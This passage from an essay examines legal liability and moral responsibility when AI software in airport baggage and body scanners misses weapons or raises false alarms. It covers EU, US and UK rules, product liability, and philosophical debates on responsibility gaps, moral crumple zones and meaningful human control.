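| EDS without APID, installed before 1 July 2023 | Screener | Screener resolves it, with a further check if the object's identity is unclear |
| EDS without APID, installed later | Screener | Further check |
| EDS with APID | Screener or software | Further check for explosives alarms; screener resolves APID alarms |

The regulation gives the software an implied rather than express power to clear bags. If the software has analysed the image and neither detector has raised an alarm, the regulation does not require anyone to look at it.

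An airport that adds APID software to an older scanner loses the exception in the second row, so its screeners can no longer dismiss explosives alarms from the image. Suppose the scanner raises a false explosives alarm on 50 of every 1,000 harmless bags, and screeners used to dismiss 45 of those alarms. The number of harmless bags that need a further check because of these alarms rises from five to 50, so some of the work that the airport saves at the display moves to the search table.

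Two later amendments, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), left the division of authority unchanged. The 2025 amendment revised some duties relevant to automated screening. Airports must test each piece of security equipment when they install it and routinely afterwards, often enough to notice a loss of detection capability reasonably soon. People who operate X-ray or EDS equipment already had to pass a standardised image test for their first certificate and each renewal. Since January 2026, any institute that runs this test for the authority has had to be independent of the companies that employ screeners and the instructors who train them. Screeners who fail to renew in time, normally within three months, lose their security entitlements.

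Alarm-only viewing may also weaken the protection of the 20-minute limit on reviewing images. According to EUR-Lex, the limit applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. A screener who sees one bag in ten may have pauses between images, so an airport could argue that the limit no longer applies.

### What states and airport operators must do

The rules do not make any individual responsible for a bag that triggers no alarm. Each country decides in its national security programme which organisation has the duty to ensure proper screening. This may be a public authority, the airport operator, an airline or a screening company.

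The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008* (2008), on which the detailed rules are based, requires every member state to have a national security programme. If several bodies deal with aviation security, the state must make one of them the authority in charge of coordination and monitoring. The state must also run a quality control programme that regularly covers every airport. Each airport operator must write a security programme that describes how the operator checks its own compliance, and submit it to the authority. Screening companies have similar duties if the national programme makes them responsible for security measures.

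After a failure, a lawyer would want to see the national programme first, but the authority gives operators only the parts they need to know.

A state may set stricter rules than the common ones. On the basis of a risk assessment, it could require screeners to view every image even where EU law accepts software, provided the measure is proportionate and doesn't discriminate. It must also set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for infringements. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/247* (2026) introduced an annex on quality control that gives the usual order of enforcement: written advice, a formal warning, an enforcement notice, and then administrative sanctions or legal proceedings. The authority may skip steps when a deficiency is serious or keeps recurring.

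These penalties apply to breaches of the rules, and a missed weapon is not in itself proof of a breach. Screeners must resolve APID alarms so as to "reasonably ensure" that no prohibited articles get through, which is a duty to take adequate care rather than a guarantee. If an airport uses the tested software version with the listed trays, follows the approved procedure and carries out its routine tests, the authority may have no breach to punish even if the software misses a gun. The authority could also penalise an airport that skipped its tests even if nothing dangerous got through.

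An airport that learns of a weakness may have to report it, though. Under the new annex, the discovery of a vulnerability is a "security occurrence", and any occurrence that could affect passengers' safety is a "security incident", which operators must report. An airport that found its software regularly missed one type of knife would probably have to report it.

The rules for using a scanner can also change after it has been approved and an airport has bought it. In July 2024, for example, the European Commission (2024) adopted urgent measures on liquids for cabin-baggage scanners that met an explosives standard called C3.

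### Standards that the public cannot read

The EU has three performance standards for APID software. The attachment on their requirements only refers the reader to Decision C(2015) 8005, which the Commission doesn't publish. The 2026 amendment requires explosive detection systems (EDS) installed from September 2027 to meet "standard 3.2", but doesn't state how this differs from standard 3.1.

Regulation 300/2008 is the legal basis for this secrecy. The Commission should generally publish measures that directly affect passengers, but detailed measures containing sensitive security information are classified. The reports of the Commission's unannounced airport inspections and the authorities' replies are also classified.

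In 2005, staff at Vienna airport made a passenger, Gottfried Heinrich, leave an aircraft because he had tennis rackets in his cabin baggage. The EU's rules on prohibited articles were in an annex that it had never published. In 2009, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Heinrich* that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals because it had not been published.

*Heinrich* protects passengers from duties they had no way of knowing, but it doesn't entitle them to read the standards meant to protect them, such as the minimum hit rate for APID software. This is a serious problem for an injured passenger who has to prove that the software was not good enough.

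### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to airport screening software. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists Regulation 300/2008 among the existing laws that keep their own approval systems, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems under those laws from most of the Act. The main provision that still applies is Article 102, which adds a sentence to Regulation 300/2008 requiring the Commission to take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules on the specifications, approval and use of AI security equipment. The regulation's consolidated text of August 2026 includes this sentence.

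The sentence places no duty on the airport or the software company, and it leaves the Commission some freedom to depart from the requirements. The Commission wrote the APID rules in 2023, before the AI Act existed, so it had no such instruction when it allowed software to replace the screener.

The human oversight requirement, if it applied, would probably not rule out alarm-only viewing, because Article 14 doesn't demand that a person check every result. But a screener can override only an alarm, because a bag without one never reaches the display. To make oversight meaningful, the Commission could require airports to send known test items through the software and let supervisors return to full viewing when the results are poor.

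At borders, the Act works differently. Annex III lists several high-risk uses in migration, asylum and border control:

- polygraphs and similar tools
- assessing the risk that a traveller poses, including security, health and irregular migration risks
- helping officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits
- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when verifying travel documents.

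Software that searches an X-ray image of a truck for a hidden person would seem to fit the last of these, but software that searches the same image for drugs does not obviously fit any of them. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect, a customs service could therefore have to provide human oversight when a scanner's software searches for people but not when it searches for drugs.

### Suing the manufacturer in Europe

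The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software, even if they were not negligent. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that law covers software on its own. The APID software that Frankfurt Airport had in use by January 2026 predates the cutoff, although a later update could bring it under the new law if it changed the product substantially.

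A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, one factor the court must consider is any failure to fulfil that purpose. This factor fits detection software well.

A missed pistol is clearly such a failure, but expecting any detector to find everything would be unreasonable. Software that detected 90% of pistols in the laboratory misses ten in every 100 even when it performs as well in use. The claimant would therefore have to show that this software did worse than it should have, or that 90% was too low.

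The directive makes this easier in some respects. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting confidential information. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes a defect. It may also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The court also presumes a defect when a product breaches mandatory safety requirements, but a claimant can hardly use this presumption when the requirements are secret.

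The manufacturer might reply that its software had passed the official test. That would be useful evidence, but not a complete defence. The directive excuses a defect that results from obeying the law, but a minimum hit rate doesn't prevent a manufacturer from making software that detects more weapons.

Claims against an airport operator, a screening company or a government mostly depend on national law. In Germany, for instance, aviation security checks are a public task, and the state is generally liable for an official's negligence instead of the official. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to help people who bring negligence claims over AI, but it later withdrew the proposal.

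### Claims in the United States

A traveller harmed by the negligence of a Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officer normally sues the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The officer is personally immune from claims for negligence at work. The Act bars many claims for intentional wrongs, including assault and false arrest, unless an "investigative or law enforcement officer" committed them. It defines such an officer as one with the legal power to execute searches, seize evidence or make arrests.

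The issue in *Pellegrino v. TSA* was whether airport screeners meet that definition. Police arrested Nadine Pellegrino at Philadelphia airport in 2006 after a dispute with screeners over the search of her bags. She alleged that the screeners had falsely accused her. The government argued that checkpoint inspections were not the kind of search Congress meant. In 2019, the full Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected that argument and allowed her claims to proceed. Several other appeals courts have since agreed.

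*Pellegrino* concerns what officers do to people, so it applies to a false alarm only if an officer then commits a wrong. A lawful, careful search doesn't become an assault because the alarm that prompted it was false.

Claims over missed weapons face a different obstacle, the Tort Claims Act's discretionary function exception. It protects policy choices but not an employee's failure to follow a mandatory instruction. If an officer has to examine every image and lets one pass without looking, a claimant can argue that the officer broke a mandatory instruction. If TSA has adopted alarm-only viewing and the software raises no alarm, no officer has broken an instruction. The claimant would have to challenge TSA's decision to use the procedure, which a court would probably treat as a policy choice. Alarm-only viewing could therefore reduce the government's exposure to liability for the same missed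 weapon.

The SAFETY Act of 2002 separately protects suppliers of anti-terrorism products or services that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has designated. If a claim arises from an act of terrorism, the supplier's liability can't exceed the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry, and the court can't award punitive damages. Suppliers can also obtain a certification, which creates a presumption that they have a complete defence. A claimant can overcome this presumption only by showing that the supplier acted fraudulently or with wilful misconduct when it submitted information to DHS.

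These protections don't cover ordinary false alarms or a misplaced pistol that goes off by accident. DHS decides whether an event counts as terrorism. As TSA's parent department, it also sets the detection standards and buys much of the equipment, which gives it considerable influence over cases where its own agency may be at fault.

The federal government has another set of rules for its own use of AI. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies were to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor their performance, train their operators, ensure human oversight and offer affected people a way to seek review.

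Alarm-only software seems to meet this definition, since its output determines whether any officer looks at a bag. For software that only draws frames, TSA could argue that the officer's judgement is the main basis for the decision. The memorandum exempts national security systems and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive requirements. It is an instruction within government, so a traveller can't sue over a breach of it as if it were a statute. However, a missing test or assessment might still be useful evidence of carelessness.

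### What Gold+ would change

Private companies would do more of this work under TSA's Gold+ plan. Airports can choose whether to join, and FedScoop reports that several have. A draft work statement calls for "complete, turnkey solutions", meaning that a vendor would supply, manage and maintain the screening technology and provide the staff. The American Federation of Government Employees, which represents 47,000 TSA officers at 400 airports, says the plan is a step backwards from the system Congress created after the September 2001 attacks.

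The Tort Claims Act doesn't cover the government's contractors, so a traveller with a complaint about a private screener would usually have to sue the company under state law. The traveller might then get a jury trial and punitive damages, neither of which the Act allows. The traveller also wouldn't have to rely on *Pellegrino* to sue for false arrest or assault.

San Francisco's airport has used private screeners under TSA supervision for years. The statute behind that programme protects airport operators from claims over a screening company's negligence but leaves the company liable, except where the SAFETY Act protects it. If Gold+ contracts come under the same statute, an airport could join without taking on the vendor's liability. The contracts could also require vendors to compensate the government for claims, or the government to compensate vendors.

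Gold+ might help people with a claim by making one company responsible for both the officers and the software. At present, a supplier can blame an officer for ignoring an alarm, and TSA can blame the supplier for the software's many false alarms. But the company would also hold most of the records and have a commercial reason to keep queues short and limit further checks. TSA would need independent access to the alarm data to supervise the company properly.

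### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the EU's aviation security rules after leaving the union but has been moving them out of public view. The *Aviation Security (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) removed the chapter on security equipment from published law in June 2024. According to the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Aviation Security (Amendment, Revocation and Consequential Provision) Regulations* (2026), the last substantive chapter, on recruitment and training, will be removed on 25 January 2027, together with Regulation 300/2008.

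The replacement is the Single Consolidated Direction, a set of orders from the Transport Secretary to the industry. The department argues that publishing it would help hostile actors get around security measures. The department also wants to be able to change the rules very quickly when a threat appears. Parliament receives an annual report on the number of directions but not their contents.

The department says the requirements will stay the same "with some limited exceptions". But a passenger can no longer find out from published legislation whether a person has to view each image. An airport that disobeys a direction without a reasonable excuse can commit a criminal offence under the Aviation Security Act 1982. Injured people must rely mainly on the law of negligence and the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and it is unsettled whether software alone is a product under that Act.

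### A missed weapon in a bag that no person viewed

Suppose a passenger carries a pistol through an EU checkpoint that uses alarm-only viewing. The software raises no alarm, so no screener sees the image, and the passenger later shoots another traveller on an international flight. The injured traveller can sue the attacker, who may have little money.

Of the other defendants, the airline is often the easiest to hold liable. Under the Montreal Convention, it is liable for bodily injury from an accident on board, and courts have generally treated hijackings and similar attacks as accidents. For damages up to 151,880 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000), the airline can't avoid liability by showing that it took proper care. It is not liable for damages above that amount if it proves that it was not negligent or that only somebody else was at fault. An airline that pays can try to recover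 the money from the airport, the screening company or the software manufacturer.

The traveller could also sue the manufacturer under the new Product Liability Directive, if the software is recent enough. The attacker's crime wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability, because the directive doesn't allow a reduction when a third party contributed to the damage. An airline couldn't use the directive to claim for a damaged aircraft, because the directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for business.

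A negligence claim against the airport would be harder, even if the court accepted that the airport owed the traveller a duty of care. EU law allowed the airport to use the software, so the traveller would need to show that the airport broke the conditions or ignored a known weakness. The traveller would also have to prove that a person would have spotted the pistol. In the earlier example of full viewing, screeners found five of the ten threats that the software had left unmarked. That 50% chance isn't enough in a court that requires a cause to be more likely than not. The chance may be higher for a pistol, because screeners recognise guns more easily than most other weapons.

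Liability can depend heavily on whether an operator followed the authorised procedure. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, a New York jury found Pan Am guilty of wilful misconduct. The airline had X-rayed unaccompanied transfer bags instead of matching them to passengers or searching them by hand, as American rules required. An airport that withheld images from screeners on ordinary X-ray equipment today would be in a similarly weak position, because EU law requires a person to view them.

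The screener is unlikely to be sued or prosecuted, having had no image to judge. The national authority could sanction the airport or screening company for a breach of procedure, and the Commission could take legal action against a member state that had failed to supervise its airports. If the pistol had gone unnoticed and nobody had been hurt, as is usual after a miss, these measures would be the only consequences apart from a penalty for the passenger.

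In the United States, the discretionary function exception could block the injured traveller's claim against the government, and the SAFETY Act could block or limit a claim against the supplier after an act of terrorism. If both applied in full, only claims against the attacker and the airline might have much chance of success. Congress set up a compensation fund for victims of the September 2001 attacks and could do so again, but future victims have no right to one.

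The evidence that would decide either case is mostly in the defendants' hands:

- the stored X-ray image and the alarm log
- the software version, alarm threshold and tray in use that day
- the acceptance test and the latest routine tests
- earlier reports of similar misses
- the official test report and the pass mark.

The image is the most valuable item, because experts could run the same software on it again and ask screeners whether they see the pistol. A claimant's lawyer should ask for it immediately, before the scanner overwrites it. In American federal courts, a party may get access to specific sensitive security information after showing a substantial need for it and passing a background check. In Europe, access depends on national procedure and on whether a judge may see classified documents.

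### A traveller harmed by a false alarm

A false alarm can cause anything from a short delay to a physical injury, and the law treats these very differently. For example, a body scanner might wrongly mark a traveller's abdomen, and the pat-down that follows might reopen a surgical wound.

In the EU, the traveller could sue whichever body is responsible for the officer for a careless search. The new directive would also cover the wound as a personal injury if a defect in the scanner's software had caused it. The manufacturer would reply that false alarms are normal and that the officer caused the wound. This argument would be strong if the scanner had performed as expected, but weaker if the traveller could show that it raised far more false alarms on people with surgical dressings and that the manufacturer knew this.

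A claim under the directive requires death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or loss of property or data, so humiliation or a missed flight would not be enough. National law may compensate a discriminatory or unlawful search more generously, which matters to people whose headwear or hair triggers alarms on almost every trip.

In the United States, the traveller would first have to submit an administrative claim to TSA within two years. A claim over a careless pat-down would be for negligence, and *Pellegrino* would apply only if the officer had committed an intentional wrong such as assault. The SAFETY Act would not limit a claim against the scanner's manufacturer, because no terrorist act caused the injury. At a Gold+ airport with private screeners, the traveller would probably sue the screening company.

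An authority can't sanction an airport just because a machine raised a false alarm. But an airport could breach passengers' rights under the EU rules on body scanners. These rules let passengers refuse the scanner and choose another method that includes at least a hand search, and they require staff to tell passengers about this option beforehand.

Privacy rules make a false alarm hard to prove. According to EUR-Lex, body scanners in the EU may not link images to a passenger's identity or store them, even when software does the analysis. The traveller may never obtain the image that triggered the search. Other evidence includes witnesses, medical records, checkpoint video and any written report of the incident. EU data protection law gives people a right to copies of their personal data, such as video in which they appear, subject to security exceptions.

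A traveller whose bag set off the alarm has a better chance of proving a defect, because EU law has no similar ban on storing images of bags. But an image of a harmless bag marked with a red frame proves only one mistake. To show a defect, the traveller needs the false alarm rate for similar bags or passengers, which an airport can't supply if it never records the outcome of its searches.

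## Moral responsibility for a missed item or a wrongful search

Someone may deserve blame for a missed weapon even if no court would find anyone liable. Blame usually requires that the person had control, meaning that they could have acted otherwise, and that they knew what they were doing or were in a position to find out. A screener who clears a bag without looking at its image meets both conditions, while one who was working in another lane meets neither.

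An error can also create duties that don't depend on blame, such as explaining it to the victim, paying compensation and preventing a repeat. If a careful screener misses a knife that most colleagues would also have missed, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The airport should still find out why the knife was missed, and a passenger injured with it has a fair claim to an explanation and compensation.

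Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defends a duty to explain that doesn't require fault. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them a second time. He owes them an account of what he did and an assurance that he took care, though the account can be short when the facts are clear. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. He admits that most philosophers don't recognise this form of responsibility. Some deny that the driver has anything to answer for, because the accident reflects no judgement of his.

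### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. The argument has five steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do. The operator is responsible when the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it doesn't.
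3. The maker of a neural network can't read what it has learned from its weights and can only test how it behaves. If the network keeps learning in use, even the tests go out of date.
4. Operators often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, has better information than they do or would cost too much to watch.
5. For some errors, therefore, neither maker nor operator had enough control, and holding them responsible would be unjust.

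Matthias adds that society can't do without these machines, so it has to deal with the gap.

One of Matthias's examples resembles baggage screening. A program looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false positives. Matthias thinks the programmer did the best anyone could and isn't to blame when the program wrongly reports cancer. An experienced pathologist could check each result and take responsibility for it, but the program is meant for places that don't have one.

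This argument applies only partly to baggage software. ECAC lists approved detectors by version number, so a detector presumably stays the same until someone installs a new version. Its makers may be unable to explain a particular miss, but testers can measure how often it misses. Unlike the remote clinic, an airport has someone who could look at the image. Matthias counts cost as a reason why supervision may be impossible, but cost is a weak excuse for an organisation that could have paid for supervision and decided not to.

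The strongest reply is that people chose the error rate. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, call the reliability that a system must have its "tolerance level". Setting it means weighing the cost of a better system against the harm from failures, and considering who would suffer that harm. In their example of a bridge, an engineer must build it to the required standard, an official must inspect it and drivers must obey the weight limit. If it collapses in conditions it should have withstood, at least one of them is responsible.

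In baggage screening, the developer sets the alarm threshold, the regulator sets the pass mark and the airport chooses the procedure. None of them can predict which knife the software will miss. But if its hit rate is 90%, the chance that it catches every one of 100 knives is about one in 38,000, so anyone who accepted that rate knew that knives would get through.

Matthias anticipated this reply in a footnote, where he rejects statistics because they are no guarantee against an error. He is right that they don't identify a person who could have prevented a particular miss. But others can use them to judge whether the risk was reasonable to accept, and that is enough to hold the people who accepted it responsible.

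The reply is weaker for an object that nobody thought to test, since nobody chose an error rate for it. Blame then depends on whether someone should have thought to test it. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, argues in a publication on autonomous weapons that people are responsible if they deploy a weapon when they knew, or should have known, that its effects would be unpredictable. By the same reasoning, an airport couldn't excuse itself by saying that its software was unpredictable.

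Simpson and Müller's reply allows that nobody is to blame for some harms, but holds that someone should still explain them or compensate for them. Suppose regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000. If the drug stays within that limit, nobody is to blame when one patient hallucinates, but the company that knowingly sells a drug with this risk is still responsible for the harm.

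*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* argues that gaps in blame are sometimes welcome. A screener, for instance, would be relieved not to carry the guilt for a bomb in a bag they never saw. That is a reason to spare the screener, but it doesn't justify leaving the victims without an explanation.

### Blame on the nearest operator

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) has nearly the opposite worry, that people will find someone to blame but choose the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

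One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots.

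Her argument can be set out as follows:

1. Automation divides control among designers, managers, regulators and operators.
2. Formal responsibility stays with the operator. American rules make the pilot in command the final authority, however much of the flying the autopilot does.
3. Certification covers the autopilot as a piece of software. If it hands over control in the specified way, it has worked correctly, even if the handover leaves the pilots confused.
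4. When the failure lies in how person and machine work together, the person is therefore the only part that investigators can call faulty.
5. Operators thus absorb more blame than their control justifies.

Much of this carries over to airports, because ECAC's tests measure the equipment and not how well screeners work with it. If a screener clears a bag despite a true alarm, the log for that bag shows a red frame and the screener's wrong decision, so the software looks faultless. The hundreds of false alarms that the screener correctly dismissed are in other entries, which an investigator may never open. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* supports Elish on certification, arguing that laboratory results aren't enough because a system's reliability depends on who uses it and where.

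The best objection is that operators sometimes deserve the blame. Elish accepts that operators made the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant worse by shutting off pumps, although their control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level. To show that they were blamed too much, she would have to establish how much blame they deserved, but her article is about how the public perceives blame. A few famous accidents also can't show how common the pattern is.

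Elish herself describes a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. The operators had no sign of a malfunction except their patients' pain, and investigators had months to work before the press took an interest. A screener would therefore be most exposed to blame after a sudden, widely reported attack in which the software had marked the weapon. If the software had kept the image off the display, the case would look more like the Therac-25.

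### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a better measure of what an operator deserves. They start from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control in the right way, and argue that being present isn't enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but has little control over it. They then set two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

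The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Software that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background illustrates a failure to meet it. The software gave correct answers but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Detection software would fail in the same way if it had learned to recognise the trays in its training images instead of the knives.

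The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. A gap in responsibility opens when these two kinds of understanding belong to different people. In a military example, the programmers know the system's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the system. The same could happen at an airport if a developer knew which items the software tended to miss and relied on screeners to catch them, while the screeners believed it missed almost nothing.

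People can also be responsible for an error because of an earlier decision, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the decision to drink. Operators should check beforehand whether the equipment lets them do their job, and designers have to make that check possible. If the operator couldn't have discovered the problem, the people who designed, maintained or approved the system are responsible instead.

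A serious objection is that the tracking condition doesn't settle whose reasons count. Software with a high alarm threshold may suit a manager who wants short queues but not a passenger who wants a safe flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about this, and that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also finds an ambiguity in the existing accounts and tries to resolve it to make the idea easier for designers to apply. The account can help airports identify who is responsible, but it can't determine how many misses or needless searches are acceptable.

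### Five errors

The three arguments lead to different answers depending on how the error happened.

| Error | Who had control | Who had knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The software marked the item and the screener cleared it | The screener, over this bag; the regulator and airport, over whether screeners may clear alarms | The screener saw the mark; the developer and testers knew how often the software is right |
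| The image appeared unmarked and the screener missed the item | The screener; the airport, over training and pace | The screener saw the image; the developer knew which items the software tends to miss |
| The software withheld the image | The developer, regulator and airport | They knew that some items would pass, but not which |
| An enhancement setting made the item harder to see | Whoever chose the setting | The manufacturer; the screener only with suitable training |
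| A false alarm led to the search of an innocent person | The developer and regulator, over the number of false alarms; the officer, over how to search | All could know that most alarms are false, but not that this one was |

If the software marked the missed item, the screener seems the obvious person to blame, and probably deserves blame if they cleared the bag without studying the marked area. But in one experiment described earlier, trained screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. If half of a screener's colleagues would have cleared the same image, it is hard to argue that the screener fell below a reasonable standard. The regulator or airport that let screeners clear such alarms could have foreseen the result. Elish's warning applies most clearly to this case.

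When a screener misses an item that the software left unmarked, the screener's responsibility depends largely on what they knew about the software. If a product detects only explosives, the absence of a mark is no evidence that a bag contains no knives. A screener who knows this and still barely looks at unmarked bags is at fault. If the employer described the product simply as "threat detection", the employer shares the fault for creating false confidence. Better information may not prevent many misses, though, because screeners in the experiments knew the software's error rates and still cleared unmarked bombs.

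An image that was never displayed comes closest to Matthias's responsibility gap, because nobody knew anything about that bag. But the reply to him is also strongest here, because somebody decided that nobody would look. That decision could be defensible if the airport had measured detection with and without filtering and found no loss. An airport that never made the comparison can't use this defence. If the decision was defensible, perhaps nobody would deserve blame, but on Kiener's view the airport and the regulator would still have to answer for the miss. The screener wouldn't, because the screener had no part in causing it.

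Matthias's argument hardly applies to enhancement settings, because a function that removes metal from the image is predictable and does not learn. If the screener switched it on and forgot to return to the normal image, the mistake was the screener's, but if the airport or manufacturer had made it the default, the screener may not have realised that anything was missing. The buyer could have known better, since Michel and colleagues reported in 2007 that screeners did best with the ordinary image. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the manufacturer should also make it easy to see which setting is active and what it hides.

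The search of an innocent person differs from the other errors because the system may have worked as planned. A search that finds nothing can be justified, but it is wrongful if the officer is rough or demeaning, or if the system subjects some people to far more searches than others without a good reason. An officer who has to search after every alarm controls only how the search is done.

Matthias approves of accepting more false positives to miss fewer cancers, and airports make a similar choice with explosives. But the burden of false alarms also has to be fair, and Simpson and Müller treat fairness in spreading risk as the central moral question. A traveller on whom the scanner raises a false alarm 5% of the time can expect one search in 20 flights. If the rate is 80% for a traveller with a turban, that person can expect 16 searches in 20 flights, while both get the same protection. TSA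 can hardly claim not to know about the problem after GAO's report on headwear and hair.

### Overruling the software against the clock

Screeners who are allowed to overrule the software have little real control if their working conditions discourage them from doing so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether screeners are able and motivated to do what the rules expect, and an airport has to observe them at work to find out.

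For example, if a manager expects ten images a minute and one has an alarm that needs 20 seconds of careful checking, the screener has 40 seconds for the other nine, or about 4.4 seconds each. A typical search takes around six seconds. The screener can rush the alarm check, rush the other images or process fewer than ten images. A supervisor will notice the shortfall the same day but may never hear of a missed knife. Sending the bag for a search also lengthens the queue, so a screener under pressure has a reason to clear the bag.

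Time pressure doesn't remove all of a screener's control. The airport records described earlier link high workload to a fairly small loss of detection, so the pressure probably doesn't make the job impossible, though those records cover inserted threat images, not decisions to overrule alarms. A screener who waves through an obvious pistol to save four seconds is still to blame, but the manager who set the pace shares responsibility for errors on doubtful images.

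Screeners also have a duty to report a pace that is too fast for careful work. If they report it and the manager ignores them, most of the responsibility passes to the manager.

An airport can test how much control screeners really have. It could insert threat images and compare how often screeners dismiss correct alarms on busy and quiet shifts. It could also check whether screeners who take longer get worse ratings or shifts. If they do, the airport is penalising them for taking the care it expects.

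### Secret error rates

The case for keeping hit rates secret is strong. A list by type of item would help an attacker choose a weapon, endangering the passengers whom openness is meant to serve. Even one overall figure per product could direct attackers to the weaker airports. Authorities can't take back a published figure, and attackers could use it long before the scanners were replaced. Uncertainty about detection probably also deters some attackers, and most honest passengers could do little with the number.

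When the standard for the software is secret, outsiders can't tell a tolerable failure from an intolerable one. Simpson and Müller point out that one patient's hallucinations don't show whether a drug is staying within its permitted rate of side effects, because that takes figures for many patients. Likewise, one missed pistol doesn't show whether the software works as well as it should. If the airport tells an injured passenger that the software met a secret standard, the passenger has to trust the people whose decision is in question. Secrecy also shields a regulator that set the standard too low.

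Kiener's account allows a partial solution, because answering for a harm doesn't require a detailed technical report. A regulator could name the office that approved the procedure, state when it last measured misses at working airports and describe what it changed after the incident, all without giving a hit rate. This would count as an explanation, but it wouldn't let the passenger judge whether the accepted risk was reasonable. Someone independent would have to see the figures and assess that risk, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee with security clearance and the power to publish a verdict.

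Screeners also need the figures to weigh alarms, and checkpoint managers need them to fix weaknesses. Wider access increases the risk of a leak, which is a reason to limit each person's access to what their job requires.

Secrecy is harder to defend for false alarm rates than for hit rates. An attacker would gain much less from knowing how often a body scanner flags harmless travellers with turbans or braids, and those travellers need the figure to show that the system treats them unfairly. If a precise figure still seemed risky, the authority could publish a range.

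Secrecy about hit rates also makes it unfair to require an injured passenger to prove that the software was defective. All passengers benefit when attackers don't know the figures, so the injured passenger shouldn't have to bear the loss. A public fund could pay compensation without proof of fault, and the independent reviewer could decide who was to blame.
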